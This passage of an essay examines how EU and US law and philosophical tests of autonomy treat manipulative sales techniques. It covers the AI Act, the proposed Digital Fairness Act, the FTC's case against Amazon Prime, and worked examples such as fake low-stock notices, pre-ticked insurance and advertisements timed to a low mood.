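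The ban on manipulation took effect in February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists it first among nine prohibited practices. Amendments in 2026 added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*) and do not affect ordinary selling.

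### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. It carries over the directive's general clause, rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and blacklist. It would cover shops as well as websites, and Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the title a misnomer. The proposal isn't law yet. When it appeared, Parliament and the member states' governments still had to take positions, and the regulation would apply only twelve months after entering into force.

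Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, points out that this would close the gap left by Article 25, which applies only to platforms. The word "likely" would also make the offence easier to prove, since a regulator wouldn't have to find people the design had actually misled.

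Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that a new part of the blacklist would name ten deceptive designs as always unfair, including false low-stock claims, nagging pop-ups and pre-ticked extras. EU law already entitles customers to a refund if a trader inferred their consent to an extra payment from their failure to untick a box. Neither rule depends on why the trader ticked the box, so both treat the travel agency that ticks it only for customers likely to need insurance the same as the one that ticks it for everybody.

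The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive lists infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances, not only categories such as age, can make someone vulnerable. A widow arranging a funeral would probably qualify, but the shopper who buys chocolate because she is a bit tired on the way home probably wouldn't, even though the display works partly because she is tired.

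Another provision would require services to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use. This applies the test of resistibility, but it helps only people who know about the switch and want to look for it, and they might have to do so in every app they use. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. She also reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per EU resident, including the value of lost time. This estimate doesn't measure the effect on autonomy, because consumers can lose money or time without losing control of their choices.

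### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, applies different tests for unfairness and deception.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency needn't prove that the seller intended to mislead anyone. Deception in this sense corresponds to the trickery half of Noggle's account, in which manipulation introduces a mistake, except that Noggle describes what a manipulator does and the FTC describes what is likely to happen to a buyer. An airline's false warning that only two seats remain is clearly deceptive by this standard, while an advertisement showing a film star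 beside a perfume is deceptive only if it implies something false about the perfume.

Congress wrote three requirements for unfairness into the act in 1994. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury, consumers must not be reasonably able to avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury. A 1980 FTC statement explains the second requirement as a concern with sellers who create or exploit "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", which is close to the test of resistibility. Placing chocolate at the till would almost certainly not be unfair, since shoppers can avoid the injury by not buying it.

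The third requirement, which weighs injury against benefits, has no counterpart in any of the tests of autonomy. Suppose a confusing checkout costs a million customers $3 each in unwanted extras but saves all of the shop's ten million customers 40 cents each, because it is cheaper to run. The benefit of $4 million outweighs the injury of $3 million, so the checkout isn't legally unfair on these figures. But the benefit doesn't make the million customers' purchases any more autonomous.

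### The case against Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, accusing it of enrolling millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and deliberately making it hard to cancel. The FTC said that Amazon used dark patterns, which the agency defined in its complaint as design elements that "trick users into making decisions they would not otherwise have made".

Law & Crime lists three of the designs, using the complaint's names for them. "Forced action" meant that customers had to decide about Prime before they could complete a purchase. "Interface interference" meant that the page emphasized signing up over declining. According to the FTC, the button that completed an order sometimes didn't clearly state that it also started a subscription at $14.99 a month. "Obstruction" described the cancellation process, which Amazon reportedly called "Iliad", after Homer's long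 poem about the Trojan War. Courthouse News reports that the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the cancellation process, compared with one or two clicks to enrol.

These designs raise different problems for autonomy. Forcing someone to choose needn't weaken her control, and can strengthen it by making a default less powerful, so the objection to forced action here depends on how Amazon presented the alternatives. A customer who pressed an unclear button resembles the man who never saw the insurance box, since she subscribed without deciding to. The cancellation process didn't work through automatic thinking. A subscriber on the third page knew what she wanted and what Amazon was doing, and if she gave up, the problem was that she couldn't easily act on a decision she had already made. So part of the best-known American case about manipulative design concerns influence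 that was visible and didn't bypass reflection.

The FTC also relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the buyer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Shortly before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the first requirement by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. He could decide this from the order of the steps at checkout, without determining what any customer had understood.

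The parties settled within days of the trial's start, and Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC announced a civil penalty of $1 billion and refunds of $1.5 billion for an estimated 35 million people, which averages about $43 each. Fortune (2025) put the maximum for an eligible customer at $51, or less than three and a half months of fees. Amazon also had to:

- provide a clear button for declining Prime, in place of one labelled "No, I don't want Free Shipping";
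- disclose the price, the dates of charges, automatic renewal and how to cancel during enrolment;
- let people cancel by the method they had used to sign up, without difficulty, cost or delay;
- pay for an independent supervisor of the refunds.

According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), Amazon said it had already made these changes, some of them years earlier.

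The FTC had unusually good evidence about the company's state of mind. One internal comment called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world", and the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) accused named executives of slowing or rejecting simpler designs because those designs would hurt profits. This evidence supports the charge that Amazon wronged its customers, but it doesn't show how many of the 35 million would have refused Prime if refusing had been easy. Some may have pressed the unclear button and been glad of the free delivery, and the FTC didn't need to distinguish them from the rest to reach a settlement.

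### A right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein goes further than existing law by proposing a right not to be manipulated, which would cover conduct that falls short of fraud. He describes the core of manipulation as trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. One ground for the right is that manipulators insult their victims' agency. Another is welfare, since people usually know more than manipulators do about what is good for them. He compares the worst cases to theft, because the manipulator takes people's money or time without their real consent.

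He doesn't think lawmakers need a definition that covers every case and nothing else. A law has to identify conduct that is clearly worth stopping, and it can do that while people still disagree about flattery or background music. He also recognizes that a general ban would be vague and catch too much, so it is better to start with particular practices, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to end.

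This is a sensible way to write a statute, and the blacklists are already written like this. But it works by leaving out the difficult cases. If a law forbids hidden fees and doesn't mention chocolate at the till, we can infer only that the legislature had clearer practices to forbid, not that the chocolate display respects the dieter's autonomy.

### What the legal thresholds measure

Each rule has a nearest philosophical test, and almost all of them add conditions that the test lacks:

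| Rule | Nearest test | Added condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general clause | Does it subvert reason? | It falls short of professional diligence and is likely to affect the average consumer |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Does it subvert reason, or is it hard to resist? | The trader runs an online platform, and no other listed law covers the practice |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Is it hidden, or does it subvert reason? | It changes a decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
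| FTC Act, deception | Does it induce a mistake? | The mistake is likely to affect a reasonable consumer's conduct |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Is it hard to resist? | The injury is substantial and exceeds the benefits |

None of these legal standards depends on whether the buyer accepts her desire or would accept how it arose. A court could hardly question 35 million subscribers about their higher-order desires, and many would have a financial reason to give the answer that earned them a refund. The law comes closest to these tests when it lets the buyer decide. Under EU rules, most people who buy online have fourteen days to withdraw without giving a reason, so someone who regrets wanting a product can return it. But keeping the product, like other evidence of acceptance, is inconclusive, because a customer may be content with it or may have kept it only because she lost the packaging.

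The added conditions keep courts away from small losses and doubtful cases, so a lawful technique can still diminish autonomy. A rule can also forbid a technique that doesn't. Suppose 1,000 websites pre-tick an insurance box, 900 of them purely for commission and 100 as honest advice. Each dishonest box costs customers £5,000 a year, each honest one benefits them by £2,000, and it costs £1,500 to find out which kind a site is using. Compared with having no rule, banning every box is worth

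900 × £5,000 − 100 × £2,000 = £4.3 million,

while investigating each site and banning only the dishonest boxes is worth

900 × £5,000 − 1,000 × £1,500 = £3 million.

The total ban is the better rule on these figures, even though it removes a hundred boxes that gave customers a good reason to buy. If an investigation cost £100 instead, the second policy would be worth £4.4 million, and the law should allow the honest boxes. The better legal rule would then be different, although the boxes would affect customers' autonomy exactly as before.

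## Judging five ordinary sales techniques

A regulator may have good reason to ban every pre-ticked insurance box, but to judge whether one box interfered with her own choice, a customer has to look at that box. Suppose she meets five sales techniques in a day. A supermarket lets the smell of baking bread drift to its entrance. A hotel website tells her that only two rooms are left, and a travel agency's checkout page has the insurance box already ticked. In the evening, a language app she chose reminds her that she is about to break a 60-day streak. At eleven at night, a clothes shop shows her an advertisement because software predicts she is feeling low.

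Taking the tests in order gives these results:

| Technique | Bypasses reason? | Desire accepted? | Acceptance independent? | Process acceptable? | Resistible? | Seller's aims and stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell of bread | Partly, though hunger is a reason to buy food | Usually, but not by a dieter | Yes | Usually if the bread is real, less often if a machine makes the smell | Easy to walk past, hard not to smell | Profit; one of many cues in the shop |
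| "Only two left" | No | Usually | Yes if true, no if invented | Yes if true, no if invented | Easy to refuse, hard to check | Informs if true, exploits if invented; often appears with other alerts |
| Ticked insurance | Only if the buyer never sees the box | Some buyers never form a desire | Yes if the tick is honest advice | Depends on why the agency ticked it | Easy once noticed | Advice or commission; often one of several extras |
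| Streak reminders | Partly | Usually | Usually, unless the streak replaces the goal | Yes, while the user still wants them | Easy at first, harder as the streak grows | The user chose the nudge; paid offers change the aim |
| Advertisement timed to low mood | Partly | Perhaps only that night | Doubtful | Rarely | Harder than usual, by design | Exploits a weakness; can adapt and repeat |

No technique gets the same answer from every test, so each verdict depends on which test matters most in that case.

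### The smell of bread

The Independent (2011) reported that a grocery in Brooklyn used machines to pump in artificial smells of bread and chocolate. Taipei Times (2011) described supermarkets that smelled of baking bread "even when the ovens are empty", and reported that retailers were wary of discussing the practice in case people accused them of manipulation.

Scenting a shop may raise sales less than retailers hope. Ed Cohen's *Smellbound* (2012) mentions a study in which customers of a scented shop spent more than twice as much as usual. But in a meta-analysis summarized in the American Marketing Association's *Delivering an Optimal In-Store Shopping Experience with Scent* (2019), Holger Roschk and Masoumeh Hosseinpour predict that a pleasant scent raises spending by 3 per cent in average conditions and 23 per cent in the most favourable ones, and can also reduce it. A smell also doesn't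 necessarily sell the product it suggests. In a brain-scan study described in Resource, a magazine at Wageningen, the smell of bread activated people's reward system but made them more likely to choose biscuits, while the smell of warm wood made them more likely to choose brown bread.

*Smellbound* sets out an argument by the marketing scholars Kevin Bradford and Debra Desrochers. They see nothing wrong with a bakery whose own bread makes people hungry, but they object when a shop adds a scent to influence customers without their knowledge. Customers can ignore a poster, but smell is "a sense we cannot suspend", and few people know that shops use it this way.

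Their argument doesn't distinguish smelling the bread from buying it. A shopper can't decide not to smell the bread, but she can easily choose not to buy a loaf. The claim about awareness is stronger. In the virtual supermarket experiment reported in *From the store to the kitchen*, Phillips, Kapitan and Rush (2024) set their scent machines so that people were unaware of the smell until someone drew their attention to it. When the researchers asked, 58 per cent of those exposed to a bakery scent said they had noticed one. On German trains, according to the Keller Center's *Are You on the Right Scent?*, most passengers didn't notice an added scent even at its strongest. But a smell that people detect as soon as someone mentions it isn't hidden in the strict sense, which requires that they couldn't easily become aware of it.

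Bradford and Desrochers are right to distinguish the two smells, but a better reason to do so is that the smell from a machine, unlike the smell from a working oven, is no evidence of fresh bread. A customer who follows it to the bakery counter expecting a warm loaf has made a mistake that the shop arranged. Signs can reinforce the mistake. Sustain's *Loaf-tanning salon lies?* discusses the aroma in British supermarkets alongside labels such as "freshly baked in-store today", and reports that trading standards officers were investigating seven of the ten largest chains.

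The smell of real baking leaves most customers' autonomy as it was. It may diminish a dieter's, much as chocolate at the till does, and some people are probably more vulnerable than others. *Ambient Odor Exposure Affects Food Intake and Sensory Specific Appetite in Obese Women* (Proserpio, Invitti and colleagues, 2019) mentions reports that severely obese people respond more strongly to sensory cues than lean people do. Still, it would be harsh to say that a baker violates anyone's autonomy by baking. A machine that gives off an artificial baking smell also diminishes the autonomy of customers whom it deceives. Because the shop intends the deception, the charge of violation is fair in their case, but not in the case of customers who merely find the smell pleasant.

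### "Only two left"

In a 2019 study of about 11,000 shopping websites, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues found low-stock notices on several hundred. On some of these sites, software generated fake stock numbers.

A true notice gives the traveller a reason to hurry, and an invented one only seems to. Take some invented figures. Waiting until morning is worth £20 to her, because she might find somewhere better, and losing the room would cost her £50. If two rooms really are left and there is a 60 per cent chance that both will sell overnight, waiting has an expected cost of

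0.6 × £50 = £30,

so she should book now. If forty rooms are left and the chance is 2 per cent, waiting costs her an expected £1, and she should go to bed. An invented notice makes her act as if she were in the first situation when she is in the second.

The invented notice violates her autonomy if it changes her decision, even though it works through her reasoning, as the airline's false warning about seats does. Several tests miss this because the notice is in plain view, she knows the site wants her to hurry, she can close the page in a second, and she is probably content with her wish for a hotel room. But her ability to refuse is of little use when the site has taken away her reason to refuse. To resist sensibly, she would have to know how many rooms were left, and only the site can count them. The deception also makes her approval of booking tonight fail Dworkin's condition, and hardly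 anyone would accept the process if they understood it. Those failures matter more here than how easily she can refuse.

A true notice may still do more than inform. Cohen gives the example of someone who asks to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make some copies", which is true of everybody in the queue. Research found that this works as well as a real reason. But in the original experiment it worked when the person had five pages to copy and not when they had twenty, so people seem to examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake. Cohen argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often two aspects of the same act. A true low-stock notice is an example, since the same fact informs the traveller and makes her anxious. If her anxiety is roughly in proportion to the risk of losing the room, she does not seem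 to have lost anything.

However, a literally true message can still mislead. A hotel with forty empty rooms could release them two at a time and truthfully display "only two left on this site" all year. The traveller would draw the same false conclusion as before, so the verdict should be the same.

### Insurance already ticked

The travel website ebookers.com added cancellation insurance to the price of a flight unless the customer removed it. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that customers must opt in to such insurance. Unlike the court's ruling, a judgement about autonomy depends on how many customers wanted the insurance.

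All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20 of every 100 buyers take cover when they have to tick the box themselves, and 60 take it when the agency has ticked it already. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the tick changed at least

60 − 20 = 40

choices in every 100. Assume that it put nobody off, so that the number is exactly 40. Another 20 buyers would have taken the insurance anyway, and the remaining 40 unticked the box. The question about autonomy therefore concerns the 40 whose choices changed, and in particular how many of them would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it.

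That number depends on how the tick affected each buyer and why the agency put it there. Suppose one agency ticks the box as honest advice and another only for the commission:

| How the tick changed the choice | Buyers | Would have resisted honest advice | Would have resisted a tick for commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never saw the box | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| They took the tick as advice | 16 | 1 | 15 |
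| They suspected a sales trick but couldn't face another decision | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 13 | 32 |

Both agencies sell the same number of policies, and an experiment that measured only sales would show the same effect at each. But by Christman's test, the tick reduces the autonomy of 13 buyers in every 100 at the first agency and 32 in every 100 at the second. Most of the difference comes from the 16 who trusted the tick.

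The tests disagree most about the last group of buyers. These buyers noticed the box, guessed what it was for and could have unticked it with one click, so the influence was open and resistible. Six of the ten would also accept the influence if they thought about it again, even at the second agency. They seem entitled to make that choice, although it is a lazy one. The other four would resist on a better day. If they didn't resist because they were tired, they fail Christman's second condition, but the agency can reply that it didn't make them tired. Their autonomy is diminished, and whether the agency violated it depends on whether the agency was counting on their tiredness, for instance by putting the box on the ninth page of the checkout.

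The case of the 14 customers who never saw the box is easier to judge at either agency. They didn't decide to buy, even if the agency meant well. An honest agency that wants to advise customers can leave the box empty and put its advice in a sentence beside it.

### Streaks in a language app

The language app is the most defensible of the five cases. Someone who downloads it because it will nag her to practise has knowingly chosen to be nudged, and the nudge helps her do something she wants to do. But her consent on the first day may not cover all the ways the app's streak influences her later.

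In experiments that Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch published in 2023, people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed their streak as intact than when it showed the streak as broken, even if they had behaved the same way in both cases. Silverman and Barasch concluded that keeping a streak going becomes a goal in itself. For someone using an app to learn Italian, that goal can compete with learning the language. On day 400, she may open the app at five to midnight and repeat the easiest lesson she can find, which extends her streak but teaches her no Italian.

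She might be happy with this, as many people are with things they collect. Or she might say that she resents the number and would be relieved to lose it, but can't bring herself to. In that case the app fails the acceptance test, though it passed on the first day. The reminder is also harder to resist now, because switching it off still takes two taps but puts 400 days at risk instead of two.

If she still wants the reminders, they make her choices more self-governed, since she would otherwise spend the evening doing something she values less. If she no longer wants them, they diminish her autonomy somewhat, but the app hasn't necessarily wronged her, because it is doing what she asked. The claim that it wrongs her is stronger if the company sells her a way to repair a broken streak. The company then earns money from an attachment it created, and has a reason to strengthen that attachment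 whether or not her Italian improves. To keep her original permission, the company could ask her every few months whether the streak is still helping.

### An advertisement timed to a low mood

In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook told an advertiser that it could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. In an earlier experiment on mood, in 2012, the company filtered what roughly 700,000 users saw. Aylsworth cites the result as evidence that social media sites can manipulate people's emotions, but the filtering changed how positive or negative users' own posts were by only a tiny amount, and the experiment did not involve selling. Neither episode shows that a firm has timed an advertisement to a low mood, or how much more it would sell by doing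 so, so any verdict on this technique has to be conditional.

Suppose the clothes shop's advertisement contains no false statement and shows a coat that the woman might have liked on any day. She knows that it is an advertisement and can scroll past, and she may also approve of wanting the coat. The timing counts against the shop. She can generally resist the technique, but the shop has chosen the hour when she is least able to. At that hour, she is least able to compare the price with what else she needs that month, and a new coat is most likely to look like a remedy for feeling worthless. She would probably object if someone explained the timing to her, and if she didn't object that same night, her mood might be the reason.

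A seller can time an offer without taking advantage of impaired judgement. People who sell umbrellas when it rains are responding to a need, and rain doesn't impair their customers' judgement. The coat seller could also claim to be meeting a need, since buying clothes cheers some people up. That defence would be more convincing if the shop also withheld the offer when its software predicted that the customer couldn't afford the coat.

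Of the five techniques, this one and the invented notice most clearly violate autonomy when they work, but they don't always work. If the software is wrong and the woman is in a good mood, she decides about the coat as well as she would have at noon.

The software may also find that hour by itself. *Defining Manipulation* describes a social media platform whose AI quickly learns which videos each user is most likely to click on. Similar software could detect that a particular woman buys clothes late on Sunday nights, even if nobody at the company knows that she feels lonely then.

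### How judgement goes wrong

Some critics condemn a psychological mechanism whatever its purpose. According to Aylsworth, Santilli (1983) held that advertising by irrational means of persuasion is "always immoral", even when its end is good. That would condemn both the streak reminder and the coat advertisement. It would also condemn an app whose user has asked it, on a good day, to notice when she is low and show her photographs of her friends until she rings one of them. The app and the clothes shop both predict when she will be vulnerable and act at that time, but she chose the app's aim and method and had no say in the shop's.

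A good product doesn't excuse the technique used to sell it. If one of the 14 buyers who never saw the insurance box broke a leg in Andorra and received £9,000, she would be right to be glad of the policy, but she still wouldn't have chosen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that showing that a nudge benefits people doesn't settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them, and that hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong only when it harms. Nor does a bad product show that the technique violated the buyer's autonomy. A man who follows the smell of a real oven and buys a dreadful loaf can complain about the bread, but he has no grounds to say his autonomy was violated.

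Companies often treat silence as acceptance, and the invented insurance figures show how mistaken this can be. Suppose 3 of the second agency's 60 insured customers ask for their money back. The agency could announce that 95 per cent were satisfied. Yet 32 of the 60 would have resisted the process, so 29 of the 57 who said nothing would have objected to it. Most of the others would have bought the insurance anyway, so their silence is not evidence of what they thought of the tick.

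Ivanković and Engelen also warn against assuming too readily which decisions people consider unimportant. A man who doesn't complain about an £18 policy may think the amount is too small to argue over, or he may not have noticed the charge yet.

### Whether the line could be sharp

These verdicts use words such as "usually" and "somewhat", and Cohen thinks no theory will remove them, at least for manipulation. *Manipulation: The Anatomy* argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, with a set of typical features, none of which is necessary. Different manipulations have different subsets of these features and resemble each other as members of a family do. The more of the features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case.

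Cohen lists ten criteria, including getting into the other person's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, subverting rational control, lack of transparency, acting for one's own sake and using influence where people wouldn't expect it. The advertisement for the coat meets nearly all of these. The smell from a real oven meets few, since the baker profits from people's hunger but hides nothing, and people expect a bakery to smell of bread. Influences can also meet many of the criteria to different degrees.

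Felicia Ackerman had proposed a simpler version in 1995. According to the Stanford entry, she thought that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that the word is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and several other features, but none of them is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. This leaves it unclear why the features belong together. Cohen's answer is that they all make it apt to describe the influencer as operating a person like a machine, a metaphor that fits software triggered by a low mood better than a baker.

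A cluster of features that identifies manipulation does not measure lost autonomy. For example, whether the seller acts for his own sake has little bearing on how well the buyer governs her choice. Cohen also holds that manipulation isn't even typically bad, so a clear case of it need not be a clear case of wrongdoing. But autonomy has a blurred boundary too, since it comes in degrees and nobody can say exactly how large a loss has to be before it matters.

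Sellers could try to exploit this. Suppose a hotel website displays "only a few left". The notice is true if three rooms are left but false if three hundred are. No particular room makes the difference, because if *n* rooms are a few, it seems odd to deny that *n* + 1 are. A seller could repeat this reasoning one room at a time to defend the notice with three hundred rooms empty. The conclusion is absurd, since everyone can see that three hundred rooms aren't a few without knowing where "a few" stops. Something is therefore wrong with the reasoning, although philosophers still disagree about what.

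The same reply applies to the sales techniques. The invented notice and the smell from a working oven are on opposite sides of the boundary, wherever exactly it runs. A case can also be clear without being typical. Hampton, a psychologist who studies vague concepts, defends a "threshold model" on which something is fully a member of a category once it is similar enough to the typical members. A penguin, for example, is an odd bird but definitely a bird. An invented room count is a much less exotic manipulation than hypnosis, and it is definitely manipulation.

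People will still disagree about a faint machine-made scent or a streak on day 400. Cohen expects agreement about paradigm cases of manipulation and dispute about many others. For disputed cases, the Stanford entry reports Anne Barnhill's suggestion to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. People probably object to the scent because it leads them to expect bread from an oven that is switched off, and a sign saying where the smell comes from would remove that expectation. They may object to the streak because of the fee for repairing it, which the company could drop while keeping the reminders.
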